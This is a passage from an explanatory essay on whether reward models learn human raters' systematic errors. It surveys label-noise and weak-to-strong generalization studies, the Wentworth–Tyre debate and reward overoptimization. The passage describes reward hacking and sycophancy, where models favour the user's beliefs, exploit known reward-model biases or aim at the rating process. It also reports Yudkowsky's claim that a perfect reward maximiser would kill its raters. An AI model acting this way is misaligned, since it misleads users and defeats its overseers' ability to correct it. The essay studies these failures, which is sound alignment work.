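Yudkowsky adds that a system perfectly maximising those rewards would kill the people who assign them. This claim depends on further assumptions about how powerful the system is, so someone can accept the four points above without accepting it.

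The audits and edited-pair tests support the first point well. The second follows from arithmetic. Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose the better answer 90% of the time in nine pairs out of ten. In the other tenth of pairs, the worse answer sounds more confident, and raters choose it 80% of the time. A reward model that always picks the better answer will match the raters on 83% of all pairs. One that has also learned to pick the more confident answer in that tenth will match them on 89%.

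The third point is weaker, because training also favours simple rules and usually ends before the fit is perfect. The argument therefore holds only if the raters' errors are easy to learn. *What Values May an AI Learn?* (Towards Keeperhood, 2026), an introduction to alignment on the forum LessWrong, argues that they can be as easy to learn as the behaviour developers want. Its example is an imaginary chatbot in which one part proposes text, a second predicts the user's reply, and a critic estimates the reward from the second part's internal states.

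The critic could learn to favour honesty by checking whether the text matches what the system takes to be true. It could instead check whether the text matches what the *user* takes to be true, which the system already has to track to predict the reply. The two checks are about equally complex, but the second predicts reward better because it is also right when a user misses a falsehood or marks down a true statement. With this one simple rule, the critic doesn't have to memorise those cases as exceptions.

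The tests by Fein and colleagues fit this only in part. The best of their reward models favoured a user's wrong suggestion on only 24% of the questions, so agreement with the user had not replaced accuracy. Towards Keeperhood also points out that the imaginary critic learns from scratch, whereas today's language models start from human writing, which probably helps explain why they are mostly nice. It is unclear how much of the influence of human writing survives long reinforcement learning.

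### Tolerance of wrong labels

In Zack Davis's dialogue *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* (2024), the optimist Simplicia debates the pessimist Doomimir. Simplicia asks why biased ratings would do more than make a system slightly worse, given how well neural networks learn despite bad labels.

The evidence for that tolerance is strong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained networks on pictures of handwritten digits, adding 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. Each digit had its correct label about 10.9% of the time and each of the nine wrong labels about 9.9% of the time. The best network still reached 91% accuracy on correctly labelled test pictures. With more noise, however, networks needed more correct labels. To reach 90% accuracy, a network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 random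 labels for each correct one, and about 10,000 when there were 50.

In another experiment, the researchers made some wrong labels more common than others, for instance by favouring the digit that networks most often confuse with the correct one. Accuracy held up until the most common wrong label was almost as common as the right one.

Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, proved a related result for evenly spread noise. With *K* categories and enough data, certain networks approach the best possible accuracy as long as the chance of a wrong label is below

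$$\frac{K-1}{K}$$

That allows up to 90% wrong labels for ten digits, but only 50% for a choice between two answers.

These results don't answer the pessimistic argument, because raters make a different kind of error. In the digit experiments, the wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular picture, whereas raters' errors depend on what an answer looks like. In the confident-tone example, raters choose the better answer in most pairs overall, but when the worse answer sounds more confident, they usually choose it. A network that can recognise those pairs will learn the wrong label for them. Wrong labels can outnumber correct ones without much harm only if the correct label is still the most common single label within every group of examples the model can tell apart.

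Simplicia's question still has some force, because a reward model that has learned the raters' error in one pair out of ten can be right about the other nine. Whether the damage stays that small depends on how strongly optimization pushes the policy toward answers that exploit the error.

### Strong students of weak supervisors

Tasks with known answers let researchers test more directly whether a capable model copies its supervisor's errors. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI trained a small model on correct labels, had it label new examples, and trained a larger model on those labels. The small model represents the human rater, and the larger one represents an AI system that knows more than its raters do.

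They measured success by the *performance gap recovered*:

$$\frac{\text{student}-\text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{supervisor}}$$

The ceiling is the accuracy the larger model reaches when it trains on correct labels, and a student that reaches it scores 1. The research group EleutherAI explains that a student scores 0 if it copies its supervisor perfectly, errors included.

The students usually did better than their supervisors. When Burns and colleagues trained GPT-4 on labels from a GPT-2-level model, it came close to GPT-3.5's performance on language tasks. This result required an extra training term that encouraged the student to make confident predictions even when they contradicted the labels. Larger students also repeated fewer of the supervisor's errors than smaller ones, although they had more capacity to learn those errors.

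Even so, the students copied some errors. Without the extra term, their rate of agreement with the supervisor was often higher than the supervisor's accuracy. If a supervisor is right 70% of the time and the student agrees with it 80% of the time, the student must be repeating at least a third of the supervisor's errors. Some of these would occur anyway, since both models can get a hard question wrong. But on language tasks, stopping training when accuracy on the true answers was highest recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end. The students were evidently learning errors late in training.

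Burns and colleagues then changed the kind of error while keeping the supervisor's accuracy the same. When the errors were random, students became much more accurate than their labels. Students improved little on their labels when the supervisor used a subset of the student's own internal features, which let the student reproduce the supervisor's errors. The researchers also mislabelled the longest examples, which resembles a length artifact, and students learned those errors much faster than the errors of an ordinary weak model.

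In the most extreme version, every prompt included an added sentence stating the supervisor's opinion, so the student could copy it without effort. The table shows the average share of the gap recovered.

| Training | Ordinary prompts | Prompts that include the supervisor's opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Weak labels only | about 0.2 | 0.002 |
| With the term for confident predictions | about 0.8 | 0.046 |

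This is the best evidence here on raters' errors, because only the ease of copying the errors changed, while the tasks and label accuracy stayed the same. It suggests that larger students ignored errors in the main experiments more because the errors were hard to copy than because the students could identify them as errors. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they may predict people's errors much more easily than a small model's errors. Burns and colleagues warn that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. Results were also worse for reward modelling than for the other language tasks.

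Several theories of weak-to-strong gains also depend on the strong student failing to copy its weak teacher's mistakes. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) describes a theory in which the gain appears when the student can't fit those mistakes. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) lists other explanations, including that training stops before the student fully learns them.

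Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, work out exactly which errors get through in a simple case, a student that can only combine a fixed set of features linearly. If *f* is the truth and *f* + *e* is what the supervisor reports, the student's average squared error is

$$\|Qf\|^2+\|Pe\|^2$$

where *P* keeps the part that the student can represent and *Q* keeps the rest. The student therefore inherits in full every error it can represent and filters out all others. In one example, supervisors with an average squared error of 5 leave the student with an error of either 3 or 6, depending on whether their largest error is one the student can represent.

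A more capable student has richer features, so it misses less of the truth, which shrinks the first term of the formula. But it may also represent more of the supervisor's errors, which enlarges the second. The result doesn't cover ordinary fine-tuning, which changes the features, or early stopping chosen by looking at the labels. Still, length and layout are among the easiest features for a language model to represent, so the student should learn an error that depends on them.

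Li and Cai also prove that even unlimited unlabelled data may not reveal whether the student will improve on its supervisor. They describe two situations that look identical to the developer, but training on a given supervisor's labels helps in one and hurts in the other. A limited number of correct labels is enough to tell them apart.

### When the supervisor has learned a shortcut

A supervisor that relies on a shortcut is closer to the case of dataset artifacts. *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (Liu, Dong and Lei, 2025) tested such supervisors with pretrained image networks on four datasets, including one in which the background usually indicates the type of bird. The researchers varied how many unusual pictures, such as birds on the wrong background, the supervisor and the student saw.

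When supervisors had learned from the original, unbalanced pictures and students trained on pictures with the same imbalance, the students did better on average than their supervisors on all four datasets. Giving the students a more balanced set of pictures reduced this gain. A likely reason is that the supervisors still relied on the shortcut, which fails on the unusual pictures, so students that saw more of those pictures received more wrong labels.

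The researchers improved the results by retraining each student on the pictures it was most confident about, using a loss that penalised it less for confidently disagreeing with its supervisor. Average accuracy rose in 67 of 70 comparisons. On the bird pictures, accuracy on the worst-affected group rose by 21% relative to ordinary weak-to-strong training. But a student can beat its supervisor and still use the shortcut. In the study's theory, the supervisor's errors come from having too few examples, whereas a bias that raters share would remain however many labels they provided.

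*Residual-as-Teacher* (2026) similarly reports that a student trained to match a biased teacher can inherit the teacher's errors even with abundant data. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) warns that a strong model can become confidently wrong in its teacher's blind spots, so its confidence there would be a poor guide to whether it is right. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports nearly lossless weak-to-strong training with a method that learns when to trust the teacher, but it has to learn this from correctly labelled data. For preferences, that would require at least a sample of judgements free of the artifact.

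A better learner will probably avoid copying raters' random mistakes, and perhaps some systematic ones that are hard to describe. Nothing in these experiments suggests that, without help, it will avoid copying a consistent preference for length or agreement.

### Knowing what people want and acting on it

People in this dispute often confuse whether a model represents what people want with whether training makes it act on that representation. Tyre and the alignment researcher John Wentworth separate the two questions. Wentworth was asked whether an AI system trained on many examples of happy people would learn the concept of happiness. He expects that it would use a roughly human concept in its thinking. But he expects its plans to aim at the process that produces the ratings rather than at that concept, because wherever ratings and happiness differ in training, pursuing the ratings earns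 more reward. He thinks Yudkowsky would doubt that the system would learn a human concept at all.

Evidence suggests that models can represent the right answer while learning from wrong labels. Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train simple linear classifiers on a large model's internal activations, and these averaged 72% accuracy. Accuracy rose to 78% when they first trained the large model on a weak supervisor's labels, then fitted the classifiers in the same way. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82%. The flawed labels had made the true answer easier to read from the activations, even though the model's own outputs were less accurate. However, the researchers still needed correct labels to extract that answer.

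In the experiment that put the supervisor's opinion in the prompt, training led the students to repeat that opinion, even though their results on ordinary prompts showed that they could do better than their supervisors. Similarly, the model that Sheshadri and colleagues taught about reward-model biases later exploited them. A chatbot's good answers to questions about ethics are therefore evidence that it represents what people want, but not that training has made it act accordingly.

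Wentworth's *Alignment by Default* (2020) describes a hopeful possibility based on the *natural abstraction hypothesis*, the idea that many different kinds of mind will arrive at roughly the same high-level concepts, such as "tree". If what people want is such a concept, a language model may acquire it just by learning to predict text. Preference training would then only have to select that existing concept, which could be easier than learning all the ways raters depart from it.

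That reply works better when the errors form a long, untidy list than when they fit a simple concept, such as "what the user believes" or "what a rater would approve of". A model trained on human writing will probably have learned those concepts too. Towards Keeperhood also suggests that kindness and helpfulness may be less natural as concepts than they seem to people, whose brains are built to care about them.

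Eli Tyre, Wentworth's partner in the exchange, isn't fully persuaded that the system would end up following the ratings instead of what the raters intended. Early in training, a system knows little about how raters work, so it may first learn simple rules such as "don't hurt people", and some of these may last. Tyre acknowledges that the system would have to generalise from "stabbing is bad" and "shooting is bad" to a general respect for people's bodies, but not as far as "whatever raters mark down is bad". Wentworth answers that a truly general system will act mostly by searching for plans that serve its concepts, and less from fixed habits. Tyre replies that GPT-4 already seems fairly general, yet may be closer to a collection of habits.

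The order in which a model learns things therefore matters, and it differed between experiments. The students in the weak-to-strong experiments often improved on their supervisor first and learned its errors later, which favours Tyre. But models learn shortcuts such as length early, as the preference models trained on Stack Exchange votes showed. Stopping training early may therefore prevent a model from learning subtle errors, but is unlikely to work for obvious ones.

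### Typical faces and the highest-scoring face

Grace's comparison with generated faces is mainly evidence that a network can learn to represent a complicated category without leaving out a vital part. But StyleGAN's generator produces the faces, and a reward model is more like the discriminator, which judges them.

During StyleGAN's training, the discriminator keeps learning from the generator's latest pictures, so it can correct its mistakes as the generator finds them. But developers usually keep the reward model fixed while they train the policy. If they fixed the discriminator and kept training the generator, the faces would probably become strange in ways that the discriminator scored highly. A defender of the comparison can reply that Grace's point was about what networks can learn, and that a useful assistant may not need a score that stays reliable under unlimited search.

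In practice, the KL penalty limits the search. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues varied that penalty while training a model to summarise text. As they weakened it, allowing a longer search, the reward model's scores kept rising. People's opinion of the summaries improved at first, despite the reward model's errors, but then fell.

How much a search costs depends on the kind of error. Wentworth argues that a reward model can be slightly wrong without much harm, as long as it is nowhere badly wrong. One of the comments on the exchange makes this more precise by writing the score as

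$$U=V+X$$

where *V* is the true value of an answer and *X* is the error. If the two are independent and very high values of *V* are more common than equally high values of *X*, then choosing the highest scores still selects for true value, however hard the search. Another commenter objects that errors usually aren't independent of value.

A fixed bonus for lists is one of the milder cases. Once every answer is a list, the bonus no longer separates one answer from another, so raising the score further requires improving something else. A bonus that grows with length is worse, because answers can keep getting longer. The preference for invented details that Wang and colleagues found is worse still, because the feature that raises the score also makes the answer false.
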